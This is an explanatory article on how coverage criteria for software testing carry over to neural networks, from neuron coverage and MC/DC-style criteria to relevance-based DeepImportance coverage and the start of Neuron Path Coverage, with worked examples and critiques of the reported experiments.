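# Using interpretations of a neural network's internals to decide what its tests must cover

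## Why code coverage does not carry over to neural networks

Software testing means running a program on a set of chosen inputs, called a test suite, and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. Most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers need to measure how much of the program a suite has exercised. The usual measure is coverage, which is the share of testing targets inside the program, such as its statements or branches, that the suite covers. A coverage criterion is a rule that defines these targets and specifies when an input covers one.

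A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from instructions that someone wrote. Software engineers have been designing coverage criteria for networks since 2017, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject. A coverage criterion needs a list of targets, but a network's parts are not already marked out as they are in code. One response is to build the list with the help of interpretability research, which studies what the internal parts of a network compute. The case for doing so rests on what coverage achieves for ordinary code and how little of that carries over to networks.

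### Coverage of code

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a neural network with a function that returns the larger of two numbers.

```
def larger(x, y):
    m = y
    if x > y:
        m = x
    return m
```

Its control-flow graph is a diagram of the order in which the statements can run. An arrow goes from `m = y` to the test `x > y`. Two arrows leave the test, one to `m = x` and one to `return m`. Another arrow goes from `m = x` to `return m`.

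Statement coverage takes every statement as a target. The input (5, 3) runs all four, so a suite with only that input has 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage takes the two arrows that leave the test as its targets. The input (5, 3) follows only one of them, so the suite also needs an input such as (3, 5) to follow the other. Suppose the programmer mistakenly typed `m = x` in the first line, so that the function always returns x. The input (5, 3) runs every statement and still gives the correct answer, 5. Only (3, 5) exposes the fault, by giving 3 instead of 5.

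Path coverage counts whole routes from the start of the function to its end. Here there are only two routes, so it adds nothing to branch coverage. It adds a lot when decisions follow one another. A function that finds the largest of three numbers can make two decisions in a row, which gives four branches and four paths. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) together take all four branches but only two of the paths. Twenty decisions in a row give about a million paths.

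A single decision may also join several conditions, and then branch coverage reveals little about each one. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires every condition to take both truth values, and it requires tests showing that each condition on its own can change the outcome. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4) as their example. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, already give every condition and the decision both values. For MC/DC a tester needs four, for instance these:

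| a, b, c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | false | false | true | false |
| 5, 1, 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 1, 0, 0 | false | true | true | true |
| 1, 0, 4 | false | true | false | false |

The first two rows differ only in the condition on a, and the decision flips, which shows that this condition can change the decision on its own. Rows one and three show the same for the condition on b, and rows three and four show it for the condition on c.

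Safety standards rely heavily on these criteria. DO-178C, the main document aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software, requires MC/DC for Level A software, on which continued safe flight and landing depend. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many developers thought the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, pairs statement coverage with the lowest of its four integrity levels and MC/DC with the highest, according to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020).

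Full coverage does not prove a program correct. In the faulty function above, the input (4, 4) takes the second branch and returns the right answer, so a test can cover that branch without exposing the fault. Branch coverage is still informative because a programmer writes each branch to handle a case, and a branch that no test has taken is a case left untested. Xie and colleagues explain that code coverage works because defects in ordinary software lie at particular points in its control flow and data flow, so a test suite that visits more points has more chances to reach a defect.

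*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number. Each random test has about one chance in four billion of triggering the bug. A coverage tool flags the unexecuted branch after the first run, and the tester can read the condition in the source and write the missing test.

### What changes in a network

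This research began with feedforward networks, which consist of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It passes the sum u through an activation function. The most common choice in these studies is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the network's decision is the class whose neuron has the largest value. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the decisions fit a large set of labelled examples.

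In a forward pass, the computer runs an input through the network by multiplying, adding and applying the activation function, layer after layer. It performs the same operations for every ordinary input. A malformed file might trigger some error handling, but a photograph of a cat and one of a dog execute the same lines of code. Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on fifteen networks that classified digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, or steered a car. For each network, ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough.

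*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) states that a network's code holds no information about how the network reaches its decisions. A side experiment in *DeepXplore* illustrates this, though its purpose was different. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. One copy learned from MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 digit images, and the other from a corrupted version in which 30% of the nines carried the label 1. Code coverage cannot distinguish the two copies because they run the same program. The fault came from the training data and is not in any line of code. It is spread over the weights, so it need not be in any single weight either. By Gerasimou and colleagues' count, even a LeNet model has more than 60,000 weights, and the photograph classifier VGG-16 has more than 100 million.

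A network does seem to branch at its ReLU units. Each unit is either on (u is positive and passes through) or off (the output is 0), so one could treat each on-off pattern of the network's units as a path. The analogy is mathematically sound, because the network computes a linear function of its input as long as the pattern stays fixed. But n units allow up to 2^n patterns. Sun and colleagues worked with digit classifiers that had three to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 20 to 100 neurons each. The smallest such network has 60 hidden units and so up to 2^60 patterns, roughly 10^18. Testing each pattern once, at a million tests per second, would take more than 36,000 years. The weights rule out many of the patterns, but exact methods for finding which patterns are impossible do not scale to large networks.

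Apart from the problem of size, a pattern of activity in a large network may not group inputs, whereas a path through a program groups the inputs that the programmer meant to treat alike. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) recorded the most active neuron in each layer of VGG-19, a photograph classifier with 25 layers by their count, and treated the sequence of these neurons as a pattern. Their 5,000 test photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so measuring coverage by such patterns is almost the same as counting the photographs.

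A programmer can explain the purpose of a condition such as `x > y`, but neither the developers nor the training process produces a description of what each neuron is for. Gerasimou and colleagues argue that code coverage fails because there is no specification of the inference that the network should learn, so nobody can encode the expected behaviour in control flow. Pei and colleagues draw a small network whose neurons have labels such as "Nose" and "Red", which a tester of a real network lacks, and they add in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a property in this way.

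### Counting neurons

The earliest replacement, from 2017, kept the idea of coverage and changed the targets from lines of code to neurons. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one input in the suite:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one test input) / (number of all neurons)

The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs where it should have "for at least one", but the paper's text and experiments use "for at least one".

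Pei and colleagues rescaled the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and set t at 0.75. The ten inputs that executed every line of code then covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the fifteen networks, and between 0.3% and 1.5% in the three photograph classifiers. Neuron coverage could therefore still rise after line coverage had reached its maximum. They also offered evidence that neuron activity carries information about the class. In LeNet-5, about 84 of 268 neurons were active on a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. The experiment does not support the further claim that each neuron crossing the threshold stands for one learned rule, as a branch stands for one written case.

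How much room neuron coverage has to grow also depends on the threshold. Sun and colleagues picked 25 random MNIST test images for each of ten small networks, and gave every blank pixel a random value between 0 and 0.1 because they counted pixels as neurons too. Neuron coverage was almost 100% for all ten networks, though none of the tests was an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the network gets it wrong. Sekhon reached 100% coverage with only two inputs on LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, at a threshold of 0, because most inputs activate its neurons. The search kept finding errors after coverage had reached 100%.

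Sekhon also reports 30.5% coverage for ten random inputs at a threshold of 0, which is hard to reconcile with that. The figure is exactly the average of the three that Pei and colleagues obtained for digits at 0.75, so it probably belongs to that threshold. Either way, nothing in the network determines what the threshold t should be. The same handful of images can reach full coverage at a low threshold and look inadequate at a high one.

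A network small enough to check by hand shows what full neuron coverage can miss. Let the task be to say whether the larger of two numbers x and y is greater than 1. Suppose training has produced two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(y)
- s = h1 + h2 − 1, and the decision is "yes" when s is positive

The input (2, −1) gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and s = 1, so the decision is "yes", which is correct. The input (−1, 2) gives h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and again s = 1, which is also correct. With a threshold of 0, these two tests cover both hidden units and the output, so neuron coverage is 100%. But the input (0.8, 0.8) gives a sum of 1.6 and s = 0.6, so the decision is "yes", which is wrong because neither number is greater than 1. The network has learned to add the two numbers instead of comparing each with 1. No single neuron is at fault, and passing tests had already covered each one.

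### Finer divisions of each neuron

If on and off are too coarse, one can cut the range of each neuron more finely. Ma and colleagues ran the training data through the network, noted the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, and divided the interval between them into k equal sections. Each section is a testing target, covered when some test input puts the neuron's activation inside it:

k-multisection neuron coverage = (sections covered, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

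They also added targets for activations lower or higher than any in training, because they thought these corner cases might contain faults.

This criterion does not saturate after 25 images. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 64.5% and 70.4% of the sections in three LeNet models at k = 1,000, and between 37.2% and 39.7% at k = 10,000. The drop is partly arithmetic. Each image gives each neuron one value, so 10,000 images can cover all 10,000 of a neuron's sections only if no two fall in the same one. For the photograph classifiers, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 images, which could cover at most half of the sections at k = 10,000. The images covered 13.5% on VGG-19 and 22.8% on the deeper ResNet-50. The 13.5% figure is low in good part because of the choice of k, so it does not by itself show that the photographs test the network poorly.

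Ma and colleagues were also encouraged that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to the test images, in one LeNet model from 39.7% to 52.3% at k = 10,000. But the additions doubled the suite from 10,000 images to 20,000, and this kind of coverage cannot fall as a suite grows. Without a comparison that adds 10,000 new unaltered digits instead, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the added images being adversarial. Later work directly examined whether such coverage measures correlate with finding faults, and the results for neuron coverage were discouraging.

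The small network shows that dividing each neuron's range into finer sections does not fix the weakness. One set of tests holds y at −1 while x runs from −1 to 2 in arbitrarily small steps, and a second set swaps the two. Together they take h1 and h2 through the whole range from 0 to 2, so they cover every section of both hidden units for any k. The network gets all of these tests right, because adding and comparing agree whenever one of the hidden units is 0. The error appears only when both units are active at moderate values, and a criterion defined on one neuron at a time does not require a test of that combination.

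### Pairs of neurons: MC/DC transplanted

Sun and colleagues moved from single neurons to the links between them, with MC/DC as the model. They treat a neuron in one layer as a decision and the neurons in the layer below as its conditions. In place of true and false they use the sign of a neuron, which is positive when its ReLU is on and negative when it is off. A pair made of a lower neuron i and an upper neuron j counts as covered, under what they call sign-sign coverage, when the suite contains two inputs for which

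- the sign of i changes,
- the signs of all the other neurons in i's layer stay the same, and
- the sign of j changes.

This is almost the same as the MC/DC requirement for independent effect. It also keeps the list of targets manageable, because the number of pairs grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and ten outputs has 16,680 pairs, compared with up to 2^60 on-off patterns of its hidden neurons.

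Sign-sign coverage overlooks some ways in which neurons differ from truth values. An upper neuron can switch on when no lower neuron has switched, because several of them grew a little. It can also jump from 2 to 12 without changing sign. Sun and colleagues therefore added three criteria. The first replaces the sign change in the upper neuron with a sufficient change in value, the second replaces the sign change in the lower layer with a small overall shift, and the third makes both replacements. The tester sets how large a change must be. Sun and colleagues chose factors of 2 and 5 and admitted that the choice was experimental.

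The linearity mentioned earlier let them find the pairs of inputs with linear programming, a fast standard method. They fixed the on-off pattern that a known image produces, reversed the signs of the two neurons in question, and searched for the nearest input that fits the new pattern. The method found many adversarial examples. By comparison, 100,000 random variations around a chosen image produced an adversarial example for only one network in ten. It is hard to know how much of the method's success is due to the criterion, because a procedure that seeks the smallest change to an image that will flip something inside the network is already close to finding an adversarial example, whichever pair of neurons it targets.

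Sign-sign coverage does not explain why a given pair should matter. In the MC/DC example, the condition c ≠ 4 exists because someone had a reason to exclude 4. A neuron's sign changes at zero because ReLU has its corner there, and that corner may not separate two situations that a person would want to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues extended the method to VGG-16, they used groups of neurons as conditions and decisions, sampled 2,000 pairs of groups at random, and took the condition groups to be arbitrary sets of neurons. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples, depending on the size of the groups. Those are real errors, but a tester learns little about which situations the suite still lacks from the fact that one arbitrary set of neurons independently affected another group.

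The toy network passes this check too. Changing the input from (2, −1) to (−1, −1) switches h1 and the output while h2 stays off. Changing it from (−1, 2) to (−1, −1) switches h2 and the output while h1 stays off. These three tests cover both pairs of hidden unit and output, and the network decides correctly on each, but they don't include (0.8, 0.8).

Sekhon proposed a criterion that takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires tests to cover every on-off combination of each pair among the three. Ten random digits covered 8.9% of these targets and 550 generated digits covered 31%, so the criterion is far from saturated. It does require a test with h1 and h2 both on, which is an improvement, but the input (2, 2) meets that requirement and the network handles it correctly.

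### Starting from an interpretation

All of these criteria base their targets on the form of the network, using thresholds, equal sections and signs, regardless of what the neurons contribute to the decision. Interpretation-based testing starts by examining that contribution. The tester interprets the network, selects the components that matter, divides their behaviour into targets, and counts the targets that the suite covers.

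The toy network is simple enough for a person to interpret. Its weights show that the output depends on the sum of h1 and h2, while the task concerns each number separately, so the component to select is the two hidden units taken together. The task also suggests how to divide their behaviour, because the right answer changes at 1. Each unit can be at 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1, which gives nine combinations. The tests (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which had full neuron coverage, cover two of the nine. The network errs only when both units are between 0 and 1, which is one of the seven uncovered combinations. A random test of that combination exposes the fault half of the time, so the list of uncovered targets helps a tester look for the fault but doesn't guarantee finding it. The list is useful because the interpretation was right. Someone who had judged h2 irrelevant would have drawn up three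 targets for h1 alone and could have covered them all without finding the fault.

Nobody can read a network of thousands of neurons in this way, so the reading has to be automated. Gerasimou and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to score each neuron by how much it contributed to the network's outputs on the training data, and they keep the neurons with the highest scores. They group each selected neuron's activations into clusters, which replace the equal sections of k-multisection coverage. The tests must then cover the combinations of clusters across the selected neurons. Xie and colleagues use the same kind of score to find the critical neurons in every layer for each training input. They link these neurons from layer to layer to form a path, then merge the paths of similar inputs into a smaller number of abstract paths against which new tests can be compared.

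## Important neurons as targets: DeepImportance

Gerasimou and colleagues call their method DeepImportance and its coverage criterion Importance-Driven Coverage. They reason that the neurons with the most influence on a network's decisions carry the most risk, so tests should exercise them thoroughly. A tester applies the method to one layer of a trained network and keeps the m most influential neurons.

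### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The ranking comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides an output score among the parts of the network that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and used it to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. The computation starts at the output neuron of one class, whose relevance is its score. It then moves backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed.

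Let a_j be the activation of neuron j, and let w_jk be the weight on the link from j to neuron k in the next layer. In the forward pass, j adds a_j × w_jk to the sum that k computes. The relevance of j is

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε) ] × R_k

The sum in the denominator runs over all neurons i in the same layer as j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Gerasimou and colleagues print the wrong index in that sum, so the formula here follows Bach and colleagues.)

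If ε and the biases are zero, the shares of R_k add up to exactly R_k. The total relevance is then the same in every layer and equals the class score f(x):

Σ R_j over the first layer = … = Σ R_j over the last hidden layer = f(x)

The conservation property requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, but a bias or a nonzero ε absorbs some of it. To preserve the total, Gerasimou and colleagues spread the bias's share over the neurons of the layer below.

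A layer of two neurons shows how relevance differs from activation. Neurons A and B feed two output neurons, "cat" and "dog", and there are no biases. For a certain photograph the values are:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "cat" | Weight to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The cat score is 5 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 and the dog score is 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the network outputs "cat". Relevance propagation starts with 4 at the cat neuron and gives (0 / 4) × 4 = 0 to A and (4 / 4) × 4 = 4 to B. Although A is five times as active as B, it has no relevance because it contributed only to the dog score. Neuron coverage gives the opposite result. If a tester rescales the layer to run from 0 to 1, as Pei and colleagues did, A gets the value 1 and B gets 0, so at a threshold of 0.75 the photograph covers A but not B.

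Relevance can also be negative. If the weight from A to "cat" were −0.4, A would contribute −2 and the cat score would fall to 2. A's relevance would be (−2 / 2) × 2 = −2 and B's would be (4 / 2) × 2 = 4. The two relevances still add up to the score, and A's negative relevance means that A is evidence against "cat".

Conservation alone does not guarantee scores that a tester can trust. Bach and colleagues stress that many rules satisfy it, including one that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the last example, that rule would give A a third of the score and B two thirds, or 0.67 and 1.33. These still add up to 2, but A now appears to support the decision that it worked against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, reports that even some of the standard rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect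 on the output.

In the layer just below the output, the rule without biases reduces to R_j = a_j × w_jc, the activation multiplied by the weight. This is because all the relevance starts at one output neuron c with score f(x), and the denominator also equals f(x), so the two cancel. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes more generally that in ReLU networks, the basic rule comes close to multiplying an input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that input. Gerasimou and colleagues contrast relevance with sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient alone and so measures what would change the score instead of what produced it. In the layer below the output, which most of their experiments use, the two differ only by the factor a_j.

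### From relevance to a list of targets

Relevance is calculated for one neuron on one input, but the list of target neurons has to serve the whole test suite. Gerasimou and colleagues therefore add up each neuron's relevance over all the training inputs and keep the m neurons with the highest totals. This favours neurons that serve common classes. Suppose the cat-and-dog network was trained on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and each photograph gave a relevance of 4 to the neuron for its class. The cat neuron, B, would total 3,600 and the dog neuron, A, would total 400, so with m = 1 the tester would keep only B. Gerasimou and colleagues mention normalised relevance as another way to rank the neurons, but they use the plain total in their experiments.

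The next step divides each selected neuron's activations on the training data into clusters. The algorithm is k-means, which places k centres, called centroids, so that the squared distances between the values and their nearest centroids are as small as possible. The tester does not have to choose k. The method tries several values for each neuron and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. For one activation, let A be the average distance to the other values in its cluster and B the average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette of that activation is

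(B − A) / max(A, B)

and the score of a clustering is the average over all activations. (The printed formula for A contains a sign error, which would make every distance negative.)

Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 1, 9 and 10. With the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the value 0 has A = 1 and B = 9.5, so its score is 8.5 / 9.5 = 0.89. The average over all four values is also 0.89. Splitting 9 from 10 would leave each alone in its cluster. Values alone in a cluster score 0 by convention, so the average would drop to 0.44. The neuron therefore gets two clusters.

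The resulting divisions follow the data, which improves on the equal sections of k-multisection coverage. Gerasimou and colleagues also state that the clusters correspond to semantically different features, but they do not report examining which images fall into which cluster, and they leave checking the clusters' cohesion and separation to future work. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so the method will split a neuron's activations even if they form one continuous range.

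A testing target is a choice of one cluster for each of the m neurons. A test input covers the combination whose centroids lie closest to the input's m activations. Since the list holds every combination, this amounts to picking the nearest centroid for each neuron separately. Importance-Driven Coverage is the share of combinations that the suite covers:

IDC = (number of combinations covered by at least one test input) / (number of all combinations)

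For example, three selected neurons with two clusters each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 targets. The centroids might be 0.1 and 2.0 for the first neuron, 0 and 1.5 for the second, and 0.5 and 4.0 for the third.

| Test | Activations | Combination | IDC so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 1.4, 0.7 | low, high, low | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| 2 | 1.8, 0.1, 3.5 | high, low, high | 2/8 = 25% |
| 3 | 0.3, 1.1, 0.2 | low, high, low | 2/8 = 25% |
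| 4 | 9.0, 1.9, 4.4 | high, high, high | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Tests 1 and 2 together cover both clusters of every neuron. A criterion that counted clusters one neuron at a time would give 100% coverage, though six of the eight combinations remain untested. Test 3 adds no coverage because it repeats the combination from test 1. Test 4 gives the first neuron a value of 9.0, far from both centroids and perhaps beyond anything in the training data, but the criterion still assigns it to the "high" cluster. Unlike the criteria in *DeepGauge*, Importance-Driven Coverage has no separate targets for extreme values.

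Importance-Driven Coverage can reach 100% on the toy network of the previous section without exposing its fault, which is that it adds two numbers where it should compare each with 1. Both hidden units have the same weight to the output, so a tester with m = 2 would keep both. Suppose k-means gives each unit a low and a high cluster. The inputs (−1, −1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, 2) then cover all four combinations, and the network decides correctly on each, so full coverage misses the fault at (0.8, 0.8). The method selects the right neurons, but the boundary between their clusters depends on where the training values lie and has no connection to the number 1, where the correct answer changes. If the silhouette score had been highest for three clusters, one target would have had both units at middling values, and a test of that target might have found the fault.

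### How fast the list grows

Combinations catch interactions that single neurons miss, but each added neuron multiplies the number of combinations. LeNet-5 has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. With only two clusters per neuron, there would be 2^84 targets, or about 1.9 × 10^25. At a million tests per second, covering them all would take about 600 billion years, even if every test covered a new one.

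The method keeps only a few neurons because each added neuron multiplies the number of targets by its number of clusters. In the experiments, most selected neurons had two or three clusters. Six neurons gave between 64 targets (two clusters each) and 486 (two clusters for one neuron and three for each of the others), and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984.

The tester has to choose m, and coverage depends heavily on it. On LeNet-4, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 58.8% of the combinations at m = 6, 26.9% at m = 8, 13.5% at m = 10 and 4.5% at m = 12. Each image covers exactly one combination, and there are 69,984 combinations at m = 12, so the images could cover at most about 14% of them. Low coverage at m = 12 may therefore reflect the number of combinations more than any weakness in the test suite. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest a large m for safety-critical systems and leave choosing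 m automatically to future work.

At m = 6 the suite is large enough to cover every target many times over, but about two fifths of the combinations contained no digit. Some of these may be real gaps. Others may be impossible to reach, because when two neurons respond to the same pen stroke, one will rarely or never be high while the other is low. The list does not distinguish the two cases, so a tester cannot know whether 100% is attainable.

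### Whether the selected neurons matter

Gerasimou and colleagues tested the method on five networks. Three of them, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, classify MNIST digits with 98% to 99% accuracy. The fourth has 20 layers and sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 77.7% accuracy. The fifth, Nvidia's Dave-2, predicts a steering angle from the view through a car's windscreen.

To check the selection, the DeepImportance paper compared the top neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen ones from the same layer. It propagated relevance back to the pixels to find the most relevant tenth of each image, overwrote those pixels with zeros or ones, and measured how far the neurons' activations moved. In LeNet-4, the activations moved by 4.79 on average for the selected neurons and 1.09 for the random ones. The distances were 112.0 for the selected neurons and 47.2 for the random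 ones in the CIFAR-10 network, and 2.83 and 1.16 in Dave-2.

The selection is clearly not arbitrary, but the comparison is an easy test to pass. Relevance propagation chose both the neurons and the pixels, and a pixel gets high relevance through neurons with high relevance, so changing those pixels should change those neurons. Activation is also a factor in relevance, so the method tends to pick neurons with large activations, which can change more than neurons that are usually near zero. A comparison with the most active neurons of the layer would have been a harder test. Setting the selected neurons to zero and checking whether the decision changes, which is called masking, would be even more direct, but Gerasimou and colleagues do not report doing this.

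### Noise on relevant and on random pixels

The next experiment concerned the coverage figure itself. Gerasimou and colleagues made two altered copies of each test set. In one they added noise to the 2% of pixels with the highest relevance, which is 15 pixels for a digit, and in the other they added noise to the same number of random pixels. They then added each copy to the original set and measured coverage. The figures for m = 6 are averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

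| Network | Original test set | With noise on random pixels | With noise on relevant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% ± 2.2 | 38.0% ± 2.5 | 38.8% ± 2.4 |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 64.2% ± 2.7 | 65.8% ± 2.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% ± 3.0 | 51.1% ± 2.9 | 52.1% ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% ± 1.3 | 37.9% ± 1.5 | 39.0% ± 1.4 |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% ± 0.7 | 26.0% ± 1.1 | 28.5% ± 1.1 |

Noise on relevant pixels gave higher Importance-Driven Coverage in every network, and again at m = 8, 10 and 12. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria were never higher for the relevant pixels, and were usually lower. So Importance-Driven Coverage responds to something that the older criteria miss.

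The difference is small, though. On LeNet-4 it is 1.6 points, and each of the two figures has a standard deviation of 2.7. With 64 to 486 targets, 1.6 points amounts to between one and eight combinations. The unaltered test set also varies by 2.7 points, so much of the variation probably comes from steps that all three sets share, such as the clustering, and the difference within each run could be steadier than the standard deviations suggest. Gerasimou and colleagues do not report the run-by-run differences that would show whether it is. In the table, random pixels account for 5.4 of the 7.0 points that LeNet-4 gained, so most of the gain has nothing to do with relevance.

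Gerasimou and colleagues call the images with noise on relevant pixels "semantically diverse", but a 6 with some noise along its stroke is still the same 6. Relevance propagation again picked both the pixels and the neurons, so the result shows that the two uses of the method agree. A better test of whether the criterion rewards variety in meaning would use suites that differ in something a person would recognise, such as handwriting styles or weather on the road.

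### Adversarial examples

To find out whether the criterion detects misbehaviour, Gerasimou and colleagues added adversarial examples to the MNIST test images. They used four standard attacks: the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the Basic Iterative Method, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack. As a control they added images with ordinary random noise, 97.4% of which the networks still classified correctly. At m = 6 the coverage was as follows:

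| Added to the test images | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Random noise | 36.3% | 62.0% | 48.1% |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 42.3% | 65.6% | 51.6% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 43.2% | 66.5% | 51.6% |
| Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack | 41.0% | 64.7% | 49.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 37.9% | 62.8% | 49.8% |

Every attack raised coverage more than the random noise did, including at m = 8. The experiment in *DeepGauge* had no such control. Neuron coverage on LeNet-1 stayed at 23.8% whatever inputs Gerasimou and colleagues added.

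However, the size of the increase seems to depend on how strongly an attack alters the image. The Fast Gradient Sign Method and the Basic Iterative Method gave the largest increases, and the project page by Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues says both could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and on LeNet-4 it raised coverage by only 0.8 points more than the random noise did.

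The two noise experiments report identical coverage for the original digits, so their results can be compared. Noise on 15 random pixels brought coverage to 38.0%, 64.2% and 51.1% in the three LeNet models. These figures are 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those for the Carlini and Wagner examples. A tester who chose between the two suites by coverage would therefore pick random noise over examples built to make the network fail. The criterion appears to measure how far the activations of a few neurons move, which is only loosely related to whether the network's answer is wrong.

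Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that the increase indicates an ability to detect faults, but this does not follow for natural errors, the unaltered inputs that a network gets wrong. An attack changes an image in a direction computed from the network itself, and the resulting activations may be unlike those of a badly written 4 that the network takes for a 9. Evidence about natural errors would require comparing suites of unaltered images, equal in size, to see whether those with higher coverage contain more mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network gets more than 2,200 of its 10,000 test photographs wrong, so the material for this comparison was available. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) makes the same objection to coverage criteria in general. It leaves Importance-Driven Coverage out of its comparison with fault counts because the code gave errors on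 the networks it studied, and contacting the developers did not resolve them.

The project page also reports that retraining networks with added images that raise Importance-Driven Coverage made them more robust to perturbed inputs, while adding randomly perturbed images did not. This would be a practical benefit, but the test inputs were images "whose important features are missing". If the added images had noise on their relevant pixels, as in the earlier experiment, the networks were trained on much the same kind of alteration they were tested on, and the coverage criterion may have contributed little to the gain.

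### The choice of layer

The tester must also decide which layer to examine. Gerasimou and colleagues measured coverage in different layers using the original test images and found it was generally higher in deeper ones. With four neurons chosen per layer in LeNet-4, coverage was 33.9% in the first convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image), 81.6% in the second, and 86.0% in the last hidden layer. With six neurons chosen per layer in LeNet-5, coverage rose from 12.5% to 31.0% and then 37.0%, before falling slightly to 35.8% in the last hidden layer. Adding noise to relevant pixels also raised coverage more in deeper layers, by 3.1 percentage points in the first layer of LeNet-5 and 7.6 in the last.

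They take this as confirmation that deeper layers extract more meaningful features, and they recommend the last hidden layer. But coverage may have risen simply because the deeper layers had fewer combinations, which are easier to cover. The silhouette score picks the number of clusters for each neuron, so the same m can give different numbers of combinations in different layers. They do not report these numbers. They also do not explain why the original images cover 35.8% of the combinations in LeNet-5's last hidden layer here but 47.0% in the earlier experiments, with the same layer and m. That 11-point gap is larger than any increase from noise or adversarial examples in the experiments at m = 6.

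Each list of targets also comes from a single layer, so high coverage there doesn't show what happens in other layers or how neurons in different layers work together. Xie and colleagues call this the main difference between DeepImportance and their own critical decision paths, which include the relationships among layers as well as the critical neurons within each one.

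## Paths of critical neurons as targets: Neuron Path Coverage

Xie and colleagues wanted to give neural networks a counterpart of the control-flow graph, so that testers could see which paths through a network a test suite covers. Their two criteria, together called Neuron Path Coverage, compare each test input with abstract paths that summarise how the network handled its training inputs.

### The path behind one decision

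DeepImportance adds up relevance over the whole training set before it selects any neurons. Xie and colleagues select neurons for each input separately. Suppose the network assigns an input x to a class with score f(x). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides this score among the neurons of each layer. The critical decision path of x is then a sequence of sets, one for each layer below the output. The set s for a layer holds that layer's most relevant neurons. All of them must have positive relevance, and together they must account for more than a share α of the score:

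Σ R_j over the neurons j in s > α × f(x)

For example, a layer might have five neurons with relevances of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to a score of 10. At α = 0.7, the selected neurons must total more than 7, so the path includes the top two, which total 8. At α = 0.9, the total must exceed 9, so the path also includes the neuron with relevance 2. Those three total exactly 10, but at α = 1 the total must exceed 10, so the path also includes the neuron with relevance 1. The path never includes the neuron with relevance −1, because it is evidence against the class. Depending on α, the path contains 40%, 60% or 80% of this layer's neurons. The width of the path is the average of this percentage over all layers.

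The definition of a path sets no condition on the weights between the selected neurons, although the word suggests a chain of links. The layers are still connected through the propagation of relevance, because a neuron receives its relevance from the neurons it feeds in the next layer. A neuron that feeds none of the selected neurons will therefore rarely rank high.

### Abstract paths and the decision graph

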